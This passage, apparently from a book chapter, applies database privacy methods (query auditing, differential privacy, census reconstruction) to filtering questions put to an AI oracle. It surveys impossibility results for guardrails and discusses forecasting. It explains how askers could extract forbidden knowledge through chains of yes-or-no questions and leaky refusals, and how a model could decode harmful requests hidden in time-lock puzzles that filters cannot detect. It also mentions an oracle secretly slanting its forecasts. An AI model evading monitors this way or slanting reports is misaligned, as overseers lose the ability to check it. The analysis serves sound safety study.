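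Shmatikov's slides include an example from Kobbi Nissim in which a refusal helps the asker even more. Three values lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor must prevent anyone from learning a value to within 1. The asker requests the sum of the first two, and the auditor refuses. The auditor refuses only if the sum would reveal both values to within 1, so both must be between 0 and 1 or both between 99 and 100. The asker then requests the sum of the second and third and gets 50. The second can't be 99 or more, so the first two are between 0 and 1, and the third is between 49 and 50. The asker now knows all three values to within 1. The slides compare such refusals to a witness declining to answer "on the advice of my counsel".

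*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) does not let the auditor look at the true answer when deciding whether to refuse a query. The auditor may use only the new query and the earlier queries and replies, all of which the asker already has. The asker could run the same procedure and predict the decision (hence "simulatable"), and so learns nothing new about the data from a refusal.

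Such an auditor has to consider every possible answer and refuse if any of them would expose someone. After reporting 9 as the largest of the salaries A, B and C, it must refuse to give the larger of A and B, because C might be the highest, and an answer below 9 would then reveal C. If each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, the answer would be harmless two times in three. An auditor that looked at the data would refuse only when C was the highest, but that refusal would itself reveal C.

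Some rules decide whether to refuse a query without looking at the protected data. The test for sums of salaries depends only on who is in each group, so its refusals reveal nothing about the salaries. For yes-or-no data, a strict rule against any answer that could reveal someone's value would force the auditor to refuse every count, because any count might include everyone in the group and so reveal all their diagnoses. Kenthapadi and colleagues therefore also considered a looser standard for numerical data, which permits answers that don't shift the odds about any one person's value very much.

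### How much noise is enough

The alternative to refusing queries is to answer them slightly inaccurately. Dorothy Denning observed that in every attack the asker controls which records go into the total, and she proposed calculating each answer from a random sample of those records. Others rounded the answers or added random numbers to them. All these methods require deciding how large the errors have to be.

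In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved a theorem about a database that holds one secret yes-or-no fact about each person. An attacker may name any group and ask how many of its members have a "yes", and every answer is within E of the truth. If the attacker asks about every possible group, he can reconstruct the whole database with at most 4E mistakes.

The attacker looks for any list of yeses and noes that agrees with every answer to within E. At least one exists, because the true list qualifies. Suppose his list wrongly marks m people "no". He asked about every possible group, including this one. The true count for the group is m, and his list gives 0. Both are within E of the answer he received, so m is at most 2E. The same reasoning applies to the people he wrongly marks "yes", so he makes at most 4E mistakes in all. With 1,000 people and answers that are off by up to 10, he gets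 at least 960 people right.

No one could ask about every group that can be drawn from 1,000 people, because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. Dinur and Nissim therefore proved a second version of their result, in which the attacker asks about only roughly n(log n)² random groups, where n is the number of people in the database. An ordinary computer can then reconstruct most of the data from the answers, provided the errors in them are well below √n. For 10,000 people √n is 100, so errors of 10 or 20 would not protect them.

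The theorem assumes that the attacker can choose any groups he likes, that nearly all the answers are as accurate as promised, and that he can ask enough questions. An attacker who can only choose from a menu of fixed tables has fewer queries available. An owner who wants to give accurate answers therefore has to limit how many he gives.

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, makes this trade-off exact. Let D and D′ be two databases that are identical except for one person's record. A method M of answering queries is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible answers,

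P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

If ε (epsilon) is small, the answers are almost equally likely with and without any one person's record, so no one can learn much about that person from them. For a count, the method adds a random number whose average size is 1/ε. With an ε of 0.1, answers are typically off by about 10, which hardly matters for a count of 10,000 people but makes a count of 12 useless.

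The guarantees add up. Ten answers at 0.1 each use up 1.0, and the factor e^ε rises from about 1.1 to about 2.7. For example, suppose that there is a 2% chance that an insurer will raise someone's premium because of the published answers if her record is left out. Including her record can raise the chance to at most about 2.2% after one answer and 5.4% after ten. The owner chooses a total for ε in advance, called the privacy budget, and stops answering when it runs out. (For large numbers of queries, more refined calculations give a lower total than simple addition.)

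A budget deals with several of the auditor's problems. The guarantee holds whatever the asker already knows, and if all users draw on the same budget, it also holds if they pool their answers. Each time someone repeats a query to average out the errors, they use up more of the budget. The final refusal reveals nothing about the data, because it depends only on whether the budget has run out.

### The US census

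The US Census Bureau tested the reconstruction theory on its own publications. It had protected the 2010 census mainly by swapping some households between neighbourhoods before it compiled the tables. The Bureau's researchers later treated a selection of the published tables as equations and solved them for the block, sex, age, race and ethnicity of each of the 308.7 million people counted. About 46% of the reconstructed records matched a confidential record exactly, and 71% matched if the age could be off by a year. The researchers then compared the records with commercial files that contained names and correctly identified about 52 million people, or 17% of the population.

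Because of this, the Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census. It kept the state populations exact, since these determine how many seats each state has in Congress, and added random errors to nearly all the population counts for smaller areas. It then adjusted the results so that no count was negative and the smaller areas added up to the larger ones. Users complained that a trial version with a total ε of 12.2 was too inaccurate, and the Bureau raised ε to 19.61 for the files that states use to draw electoral districts.

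Critics of the method questioned both the Bureau's experiment and the accuracy of the resulting data. The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper argued that the experiment lacked a control group. Many blocks contain people who are much alike, so random guesses would also match a lot of records. In their simulation, chance accounted for most of the matches. A team led by Christopher Kenny found that the trial data tended to undercount racially or politically mixed areas. The final files also listed some blocks as having only children as residents.

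The Bureau's researchers answered the first criticism in 2023. They showed that in 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, an attacker could verify from the published tables alone that a reconstruction was exactly right when ages were grouped into bands. Within those blocks, they inferred with 95% accuracy the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people who differed from most of their neighbours. This is a much better test than the first one, because guessing that each person was like the neighbours would get all of these people wrong.

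Privacy specialists could object that the budget was too large. An ε of 19.61 allows the probability of a result to change by a factor of about 330 million, which is hardly a guarantee. The Bureau's own tests suggest that the errors defeat reconstruction, but those tests covered only particular attacks, and differential privacy was originally attractive because it also covered attacks nobody had thought of.

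In 2025 Republican plaintiffs in Florida, looking ahead to the 2030 census, asked a federal court to rule the method unlawful. As of 2026, states still use the altered 2020 counts to draw their districts. The Bureau can calculate how much accuracy it would lose at a given level of privacy, but that calculation doesn't determine how much of either the country should want.

### What carries over to an oracle

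Someone who wants a forbidden recipe from an oracle can work the way a tracker does. Suppose that an industrial process for making a poison has five settings, such as temperature and pressure, with 16 possible values each. Only one of the 16⁵, or 1,048,576, combinations works, and testing them all at one a day would take nearly 2,900 years. But the asker could use yes-or-no questions such as "Is the best temperature for this reaction above 400 degrees?" to halve the range each time. Four such questions fix each setting, so twenty fix all five, and a chemistry student might ask any one of them.

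Judging a sequence of questions is much harder for an oracle than for a table of salaries, because no simple algebra determines what a set of chemical facts makes possible when combined. The screener would have to work out what a competent person could do with all the answers together, and perhaps only another capable AI could do that.

Pooling is also a worse problem for an oracle. A single record for all users makes sense in a department of ten. But if millions of people use an oracle, together they will ask about almost every subject, and a screener who treated them as one asker would soon refuse nearly everybody. Separate records fail against anyone with a second account, so vetting users helps here mainly by making accounts harder to get.

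Refusals from an oracle can leak information in the same way as refusals from a database. Suppose a screener reads each answer before release and withholds only the dangerous ones. A terrorist asks, one at a time, whether each of a hundred reactor designs could be turned into a bomb. He gets "no" for most of them and a refusal for three, so he knows which three to study.

A screener that decides from the question alone is like a simulatable auditor. It would refuse every question about whether a reactor could be turned into a bomb, so the terrorist would learn nothing from a hundred refusals. This policy is worse for people like the man with the garage generator. If he had thought to ask about bombs, a refusal that depended on the answer would have warned him, but a uniform refusal would have told him nothing about his own design.

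An oracle's operators could also limit how many answers each asker gets. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so an asker who gets only ten can't narrow down the million combinations to fewer than about a thousand. Refusals have to count toward the limit too, because with three possible replies, "yes", "no" and "refused", twenty questions could in principle distinguish about 3.5 billion possibilities (3²⁰) instead of a million. The limit would be easy to enforce, since it requires no judgement about what the questions mean.

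For an oracle that writes in sentences, though, such a budget is far too tight. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that printed English carries about one bit per letter. A 200-word reply would carry around 1,000 bits, fifty times as many as the twenty answers that gave away the poison. A budget that allowed one useful paragraph would be large enough to give away the recipe. The budget also stops working if the asker can go to another company's oracle when it runs out.

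### Secrets that nobody has listed

All of these methods start from a list of secrets. The owners of a database know that it contains ten secret salaries, so a program can check whether the answers reveal one. Nobody has such a list for dangerous knowledge, and the theorems about filters for AI have to do without one too. In Wentworth's story, nobody had thought of converting the generator into a bomb, so it was not on anyone's list. An auditor can check whether somebody has worked out a known secret, but it cannot check for a discovery that its designers never imagined.

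Differential privacy also depends on a difference between what people want to know and what the owner wants to hide. Researchers want to know how common a disease is, and one patient's record hardly affects the answer, so the method can hide that record and still give a useful estimate. Dual-use questions lack this difference. A vaccine researcher and a weapon developer may both want to know which mutation helps a virus infect human cells, and an answer too vague to help the weapon developer would probably not help the vaccine researcher either.

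Differential privacy can protect the people whose data went into an AI by limiting how much its answers reveal about any one record in the training data. In *Auditing Private Prediction*, Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues tested four methods that add this protection when a model answers, instead of when it is trained. The protection would matter for an oracle that had read medical files, but it wouldn't stop the oracle from explaining how to make nerve gas, since that information is in many records and doesn't depend on any one of them.

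Adding errors would also spoil most of the answers people want from an oracle. A count of diabetics that is off by ten is still useful, but a proof with one altered line is no longer a proof, and a random error in the dose of a drug could kill a patient. The errors might harm honest users more than they hinder poisoners. A poisoner told 410 degrees instead of 400 could try nearby temperatures until the reaction worked, but a doctor can't test doses on a patient that way.

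## Mathematical limits on filtering questions to an AI

A filter in front of an oracle must predict from the question alone whether the answer will be harmful, and a question's wording is a poor predictor. Among the 41,944 question-and-answer pairs collected for *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), at least 93% of the answers to questions labelled malicious were safe. Few questions drew a harmful answer from any of the seven models tested, and very few from all of them.

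Mathematicians can ask whether any filter could work perfectly. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, call a filter sound if it stops everything forbidden, permissive if it lets through everything permitted, and exact if it does both. A filter that refuses everything is sound, and one that refuses nothing is permissive, but an exact filter is much harder to achieve.

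### Questions that ask for programs or plans

Turing proved that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it halts. His result also rules out many exact filters. Suppose a checker could read any program and correctly report whether running it would ever erase a hospital's records. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P where it can't touch the records and then, if P finishes, erases them. The new program erases the records exactly when P halts. The checker could therefore tell whether any program halts, so it can't exist.

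In 1953, Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property concerning what programs do, unless all programs have the property or none do. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues applied this result to language models in *LLM Censorship* (2023), and concluded that no filter on questions or answers can reliably recognise every program with forbidden behaviour. Amer and colleagues adapted the proof to the actions a program takes while running, since a program can do damage without ever finishing.

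Their paper is about filters on answers, but the argument also applies to filters on questions if the oracle will copy out any program on request. An exact question filter would then be the impossible checker, because anyone could test a program by seeing whether the filter allows the request to copy it.

Rice's theorem rules out only a method that correctly judges whether every program is safe. It is still possible to prove that a particular program is safe. The theorem also doesn't apply if every program the oracle writes must stop within a known number of steps, because a checker can then run the program in isolation and see what it does.

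Plans can be as hard to judge as programs. For example, a plan could tell a dam operator to check the odd numbers in turn and open the floodgates on finding one that equals the sum of its smaller divisors. Mathematicians have looked for such a number for centuries without success. The plan would flood the valley only if one exists, and an expert on dams couldn't tell whether it does. Any sensible filter would refuse the plan anyway, and nothing useful would be lost.

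Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, suggest that it is also impossible to verify whether a chatbot's words will lead a human reader to do something dangerous. Amer and colleagues are more careful. Their own proof about readers assumes someone who carries out any instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory, and they say that it is not a theorem about persuasion. Their caution seems right, because a real person in the dam operator's position would lose patience or question the instructions.

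### Finite machines

Glukhov and colleagues accept that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited. If answers have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so a complete list of the harmful ones exists in principle. But for the kinds of harm that Rice's theorem covers, no single method could produce that list for every maximum length.

Franco and Gershenson show what remains of the problem for AI agents whose memory, values and running time are all limited. Deciding whether such an agent will ever run a dangerous program becomes possible, but it can take far too long. If the agent's memory holds L entries, each a whole number from 0 to B, a verifier that can only test the agent's responses may have to try

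(B + 1)^L + L − 1

different situations. For ten entries of one digit each, that is just over ten billion. Reading the agent's code doesn't help enough. The problem is then PSPACE-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

One result about AI agents also applies to question whitelists for oracles. A whitelist of approved tools gives little protection if it includes an interpreter, a program that runs any program given to it. Similarly, a whitelist of question types allows much more than it seems to if it includes "What does this program output?", since people can write many other questions as programs.

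Agents are easier to control than oracles in one respect. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can exactly enforce a ban on a list of actions if it sees every action and can stop each one. An oracle's only action is to deliver an answer, so a monitor would have to judge the answer, which is the problem the monitor was meant to avoid.

### A filter with less time than the model

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues prove a result that doesn't assume machines with unlimited computing power. Their filter sees each question before the model does and must run much faster than the model. They think this speed limit is realistic, because anyone with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use the filter to answer the questions. The filter must also accept nearly all innocent questions, so it can't refuse everything.

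The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which locks a message so that opening it takes a set amount of computing. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed the standard version in 1996. The solver squares a starting number t times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n each time. With a starting number of 3, t = 10 and n = 77, the answer is 4. Whoever made the puzzle knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 3 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The maker divides 1,024 by 6 × 10 and uses the remainder, 4, as the power instead. This gives 3⁴ = 81, which also leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 77. In a real puzzle n is so large that nobody else can find its factors, and cryptographers believe that everyone else must do all the squarings, one after another.

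Ball and colleagues show that for any model there is an altered version that behaves the same on almost all innocent questions but also responds to harmful requests hidden in innocent-looking questions. Each request is locked in a puzzle that the altered model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. If these puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, the filter can do little better than guess which questions contain a harmful request.

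They have proved that some models exist which no fast filter can make safe. They haven't shown that any model in use is like this, and they say the one in their proof may be contrived, since somebody has to build it to look for locked requests. But they argue that flaws in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them, citing a 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum that took over 60 million dollars. That is a reason to take the result seriously, but developers can't judge from it how likely the problem is.

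The requirement that the filter be "much faster" than the model is also strong. The filter's running time must be well below the model's running time raised to some fixed power less than one. If that power were a half, the theorem would apply to a model that takes a trillion steps only if the filter took well under a million. It wouldn't cover a filter that takes a hundredth as many steps as the model, which would be ten billion. Ball and colleagues also have versions that cover slower filters, but in those the model and the malicious user cooperate through a cryptographic key.

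Nobody has proved that the puzzles are hard to solve. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of its model Claude had found a theoretical weakness in lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to resist quantum computers. According to Hindustan Times' *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?*, the attack would need a quantum computer and more operations than there are atoms in the observable universe. It doesn't affect the RSA-related problem behind Ball and colleagues' puzzle, and Metz reports in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that nobody has found a practical way to break RSA. If someone did, this proof would fail, but that wouldn't make filters reliable.

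Filtering the answers as well as the questions doesn't solve the problem. Ball and colleagues also construct a model whose harmful answers can't be told apart from harmless ones, even by a filter with more computing time than the model. This result is further from practice because they construct the measure of harm as well as the model, but it does show that a harmful answer needn't look harmful. They infer that an AI may sometimes need to act, because carrying out an action can be the only way to judge its harm. For an oracle's operators, the more natural response would be to withhold the answer.

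### Answers that help both sides

A filter can also fail when it interprets the question correctly. Suppose a woman expects a colleague to bully her and asks an oracle which tactics to look out for. The colleague could ask the same question. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) ask in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* whether a clever enough answer could help only her.

One model treats an attacker and a defender as players in a single-round game where one side's gain is the other's loss. The AI can calculate better than either player but can't tell them apart, so it gives both the same advice. For almost all games of this kind, it has been proved that if the advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy, the attacker can always work out his too, as long as he can calculate whatever she can and solve systems of linear equations. He can use her best strategy to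 find which of his own moves are worth considering, then solve linear equations to find how often to use each. Real conflicts usually last longer than one round, and bullying a colleague isn't a game with fixed payoffs.

A whitelist can sometimes beat both full openness and full secrecy, if whoever writes it can tell which side each answer would help. In one example there are four equally likely situations. In two of them, knowing the situation lets the defender win, and in the other two it lets the attacker win. If the AI tells both players everything, or nothing, the defender wins half the time. If it reveals the situation only when this helps her, she wins three times in four. When the AI stays silent, the attacker can infer that he is in one of the two situations that favour him, but he has to guess which one.

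### What a safe filter costs

These theorems describe the worst case. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) describes another such proof, by Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt gets past them. This can't apply to a system that refuses everything. The proof doesn't help anyone find the prompt, and Vassilev hopes that constant testing and repair can make the search cost more than attackers are willing to spend.

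Amer and colleagues point out that their theorem puts no minimum on a filter's average error, and they describe a filter that makes few mistakes. Applied to questions, it would need a list that covers 99.9% of what people ask, and someone would have to judge every question on the list correctly. The filter would allow the harmless questions on the list and refuse everything else, so it would never allow a harmful question and would wrongly refuse fewer than one question in a thousand. But the questions worth putting to a superhuman oracle are mostly ones that nobody has asked before, so they would not be on the list and the filter would refuse them.

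*Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) marks out a region around a filter's internal representations of known harmful questions and shows how to prove that the filter flags everything inside it. A request for a garage fusion generator would probably fall outside that region, so the guarantee wouldn't cover it. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that software which only rewrites questions can't make every answer safe if it gives similar questions similar rewrites and leaves safe questions alone. Filters that can reject questions have an advantage, because this proof doesn't cover them.

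A whitelist defined by form avoids the problem of judging meaning. A simple program can check without error whether a string of symbols is a correctly written statement in the language of set theory, which would make it an exact filter for the provability oracle. The check does not determine whether the statement is true or whether a proof would do harm.

To see the price, imagine 1,000 questions, of which 50 are harmful. Thirty of the 1,000 are in formal mathematics, and one of those thirty asks for part of somebody's secret key. (The numbers are invented.)

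| Filter | Harmful questions passed | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse all | 0 of 50 | 950 of 950 |
| Allow all | 50 of 50 | 0 of 950 |
| Formal mathematics only | 1 of 50 | 921 of 950 |

The mathematics filter is nearly as safe as refusing every question, but it offers almost nothing to people who aren't mathematicians. Its value depends on how much good the 29 answers do, which can't be determined from the table.

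The one harmful question is also becoming a more realistic worry. According to CzechCrunch's *Může AI roztavit internet?*, Anthropic announced in July 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had greatly improved an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, in about 60 hours and for about $100,000 of computing. It also reports that on 12 November OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, told staff not to use AI on mathematics that could break encryption. His rule restricts mathematical questions by what their answers might make possible, which no program can check from the form of a question. Adding the rule to the whitelist would therefore close the gap, but the filter would no longer be exact.

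Refusing more questions isn't always safer. Amer and colleagues warn that a filter may hold back information people need to notice a danger or to see that the filter's rules are wrong.

### Judgement inside the oracle

Ball and colleagues conclude that an AI's intelligence can't be separated from its judgement, so developers can't make an untrusted model safe by surrounding it with filters. Unlike an external filter, an oracle that judges the questions it receives has all the time it needs to understand them and has access to the answer it is about to give, so the theorem about fast filters doesn't apply to it. Rice's theorem still applies, because even an oracle with good judgement is a program, and no program can judge every other program correctly.

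However, developers want a filter in front of the oracle because they don't trust it. The altered model in the proof correctly interprets the harmful request and complies with it. Judgement inside the oracle helps only if training has made the oracle act on it, and the theorems don't show how to do that.

As a compromise, Bengio and colleagues' guardrail for Scientist AI is a separate judge at least as capable as the system it guards. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone with such a judge would still use the untrusted system. One possible reply is that checking and inventing are different skills. A judge might need as much computing time as the oracle to recognise a weapon design, yet be unable to invent one. Ball and colleagues' main theorem limits only the filter's running time, so it does not rule out a slow judge that knows less than the oracle.

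A filter could also read the model's internal calculations while the model answers. The model would already have decoded any hidden request, so the filter wouldn't have to, but it would have to recognise the request among those calculations.

Developers can combine a filter with judgement inside the oracle. A check on form could keep a mathematics oracle from ever receiving a question about nerve gas, even if the oracle were dishonest. The oracle's own judgement would then be needed only for questions like the one about the secret key. If that judgement failed, someone could lose a key, but the filter would still keep the oracle from giving out a recipe for nerve gas.

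## Well-posed questions with clear resolution criteria: evidence from forecasting

A rule about the form of questions could allow an oracle to answer questions on almost any subject, not only mathematics, as long as each question is well-posed, meaning it has a fixed meaning, a deadline and a stated way to determine which answer was right. The organisers of forecasting tournaments already require this, because they can't rank the entrants until they know the right answers. They call the stated way to determine the right answer the "resolution criteria", and say that a question "resolves" when somebody applies the criteria to what happened.

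Decision analysts check whether a question is well posed with a thought experiment called the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who could see the whole future, but couldn't read minds, could answer it without asking what the asker meant. "Will the US economy be in trouble next year?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as trouble. "Will the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first published unemployment rate for June 2027 be above 5%?" passes. The words "first published" matter because the Bureau sometimes revises its figures.

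### Making a vague question precise

Some Silicon Valley philanthropists have started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) describes how Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch's AI forecaster about the project. "Will the project succeed?" was too vague, so he asked how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The AI gave a 7% chance for the United States, partly because it might be impossible to tell whether the rate had halved. The country has no routine count of colds, and the pandemic distorted the figures for 2020 to 2026.

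So the clairvoyant would still have to ask whose count he meant, and half of what. Finishing the job takes four more steps.

1. Define a cold, for example as a runny nose or sore throat that lasts at least two days, whatever the virus.
2. Choose a baseline. The years 2027 to 2029 would avoid the pandemic.
3. Name a source. Since none exists, somebody must pay a polling firm to ask 20,000 Americans every month whether they have had a cold.
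4. Say what happens if the source fails. If the firm has dropped the survey by 2040, the organisers annul the question.

The question is now "Will the survey's average number of colds per person in 2040 be at most half its average for 2027 to 2029?" The clairvoyant could answer this, and the philanthropists could check the answer, but it is a slightly different question from the one they cared about. It is about what people tell a pollster, and a rival's vaccine could make the answer "yes" even if the project had closed in 2030.

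### Why the rule might make an oracle safer

Herodotus tells how Croesus, king of Lydia, asked the oracle at Delphi whether to attack Persia and was told that he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and lost his own empire. The reply would have been true whether he won or lost. If he could have asked only "Will I still rule Lydia in five years?", the oracle could not have given an answer that was true either way. A well-posed question allows a short list of answers or a single number, and the number means the same to the oracle as to the reader.

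The other benefit is a record. People can compare each forecast with what happened, and after a few hundred questions they know roughly how far to trust the next one. This also gives them a way to catch slanted forecasts. Suppose an oracle adds ten percentage points to its true estimate whenever a question concerns nuclear power, and that its true estimates are all near 50%. With n such questions, chance alone typically moves the share of events that happen by about

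0.5 / √n

With 100 questions, the standard error is about five points, so a ten-point slant would usually be detectable. Detecting a two-point slant would take about 2,500 questions. Like checking a sample of answers, this method detects habitual distortion but misses a single well-placed lie.

### AI systems in forecasting tournaments

Researchers now have a fair amount of evidence on how good such a record can get. *ForecastBench* (2024), by Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues, introduced a running test that uses only questions whose answers are not yet known. Some come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and a program generates the rest from data on subjects such as armed conflicts and share prices. In the first results, language models did worse than superforecasters, people who forecast far more accurately than most.

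By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and one from Cassi AI ranked above their median forecast on the market questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute, which runs ForecastBench, last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* to comparing improving machines with a frozen human baseline. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the matter, but the institute accepts that the extrapolation gets less reliable with time and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

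Parity on the market questions may not mean much, because entrants receive the current market price with each question and could simply repeat it. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous writer, checked the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August and found that 442 had done worse than the price. After allowing for the number of tests, none, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten it. An oracle could build a respectable record by repeating market prices and still be no use on questions that people hadn't already bet on.

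The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids part of the problem by hiding its professionals' forecasts from the AI entrants. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus gave its own bots the resolution criteria and fine print with each question, and told them to give extra weight to the status quo. Metaculus compared the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots.

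The score for each question is roughly 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for the actual outcome divided by the professionals' probability for it. A score of −20 means that the professionals' probability was about 1.22 times the bots'. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the average score for each season.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Professionals' extra probability on the outcome |
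|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 12% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 19% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | 22% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

The last two gaps could easily be due to chance. The best individual people still outscored the best individual bots, but by less than before. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Adding more bots didn't help, and a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

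On 5 September 2026 an AI became the first to win the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to humans and machines. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AIs came second and fifth. Entrants forecast the price of Brent crude and whether a hantavirus outbreak would reach at least five people who had not been passengers on a particular ship. Jeffrey Liang built the winner alone in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four startups that had raised over $15 million between them.

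The human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world, and the questions covered at most the next four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the startups, compares such wins to exhibition matches. Even so, in three different contests, AI systems forecast well-posed questions about the next few months roughly as well as very good human forecasters did.

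### A poor result on science

Skill at forecasting elections and oil prices may not carry over to other subjects. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. They turned each advance into several kinds of questions, including whether it would happen by a certain date, which of four approaches would lead to it, and when it would appear.

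GPT-5.4, the best of the six models at choosing approaches, picked the right one 79.2% of the time for advances made after its training data ended, against 25% for guessing. But it got only 49.1% of the yes-or-no questions right, and none of the six scored above 52.6%. Answering "no" every time would have scored 57%. All six tended to expect advances later than they came, GPT-5.4 by a median of six and a half months. Access to earlier literature raised GPT-5.4's score for predicting dates by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Letting it search everything, including the results themselves, raised the score by another 0.44.

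The yes-or-no result is harder to interpret than it looks. One question asked whether, by December 2025, researchers would show that a certain kind of opioid compound strengthens the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening their side effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 said no because such an exact finding was unlikely to appear by then, as a careful forecaster would, but the finding did appear. A second version, altered to be false, asked about a compound that *doesn't* strengthen the pain relief. The recorded answer was "no", but another laboratory might have shown just that with another compound, and no named source could rule it out. To confirm the "no", the clairvoyant would have had to check every laboratory's records.

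GPT-5.4 also did hardly better, at about 50%, on the yes-or-no questions about advances from before its training data ended, so the questions may partly measure how well a model recognises a doctored summary. Given the same evidence, people scored 73% and the older GPT-4o scored 52.5%. But all 100 of those questions were about AI, and Wu and colleagues recruited the participants after many of the events and could only ask them to skip anything they recognised. The study is a good reason not to assume that an oracle that forecasts elections well can also predict which experiments will work, but it is weaker evidence that models' forecasts of scientific advances are near chance.

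### How often the questions are faulty

A record of accuracy depends on sound questions and correct resolution. Wu and colleagues had an AI critic vet machine-written questions, then checked its decisions against human judges on a sample of 200 events. The judges agreed with keeping 93.7% of the yes-or-no questions and 85.8% of the multiple-choice questions that the critic had kept, and thought the rest should have been removed.

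Some faults appear only when the question resolves. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites an error rate of 1% to 5% when an AI with a search engine decides what happened. Human judges make mistakes too, and the betting site Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions wrongly or controversially. Data from Metaculus give a rough upper limit on the fault rate for questions that people wrote. Metaculus scored 297 of the 327 questions in its spring tournament. If it dropped the other 30 because of faults, the rate would be 9%, but it may have dropped some for other reasons.

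An error rate of 3% sounds tolerable, but it teaches an oracle to misstate small risks. Suppose people train it on questions of which 3% have the wrong answer recorded. The oracle scores best by forecasting what the record will say. If the true chance of a reactor accident is p, the chance that the record says "accident" is

0.97p + 0.03(1 − p)

If the true chance is one in ten thousand, this comes to about 3%, which is three hundred times too high. The oracle isn't being dishonest, and its score would be excellent. So for questions about disasters, people need to check the resolutions far more carefully than the forecasts.

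Paleka and colleagues also list ways the testing goes wrong. Waiting for events takes months, so researchers often ask a model about past events that it supposedly doesn't know about, but the outcomes can leak in several ways.

- The question gives itself away. If someone asks in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth II will live to be 100 and already has the answer, it must be "no", since she would have turned 100 in 2026. In one published set at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early in this way, and in another at least 10% were trivial for the same kind of reason.
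- Search engines let the future in. A search for "Wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 gives prominence to its virology institute, which became famous only after the pandemic began.
- The model knows more than its maker states. GPT-4o, with an official cutoff of October 2023, gave the date of a presidential meeting in November 2023 when told that its cutoff was later, though it may have guessed.

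Live questions avoid these leaks, but they don't stop a forecaster from gambling. Suppose a hundred questions all depend on one election, which is a toss-up. An honest forecaster answers 50% to each and gets an average squared error of 0.25. A reckless one picks a winner and answers every question as if that result were certain, so its error is 0 half the time and 1 the other half. Its expected error is higher, but if many systems enter, one of the reckless ones will probably come top. An operator who chose an oracle by its leaderboard rank could therefore end up with a systematically overconfident one.

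The mix of questions also matters. Just over half of the 6,402 questions in one ForecastBench set came from a single database of armed conflicts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, criticizes other tests for asking about chess players' ratings and podcast rankings. People probably use such questions because they resolve cleanly, but predicting podcast rankings well is weak evidence that an oracle can be trusted on questions about a reactor. Paleka and colleagues argue that these faults make the results hard to trust, though they don't claim to have shown that any particular result is inflated. They recommend testing on live markets, with profit as the measure.

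### The trap in "what if" questions

People mostly want forecasts to choose between policies, which creates a logical problem for the rule. The chance of a recession *given that* a government cuts taxes is different from the effect of the cut on the chance of a recession.

Suppose that in 100 comparable years the economy starts out weak in 50 and strong in 50. The government usually cuts taxes when the economy is weak, and seldom otherwise. In a weak year a recession follows 80% of the time without a cut and 60% with one. In a strong year the figures are 20% and 10%. A cut therefore lowers the chance of recession in both weak and strong years.

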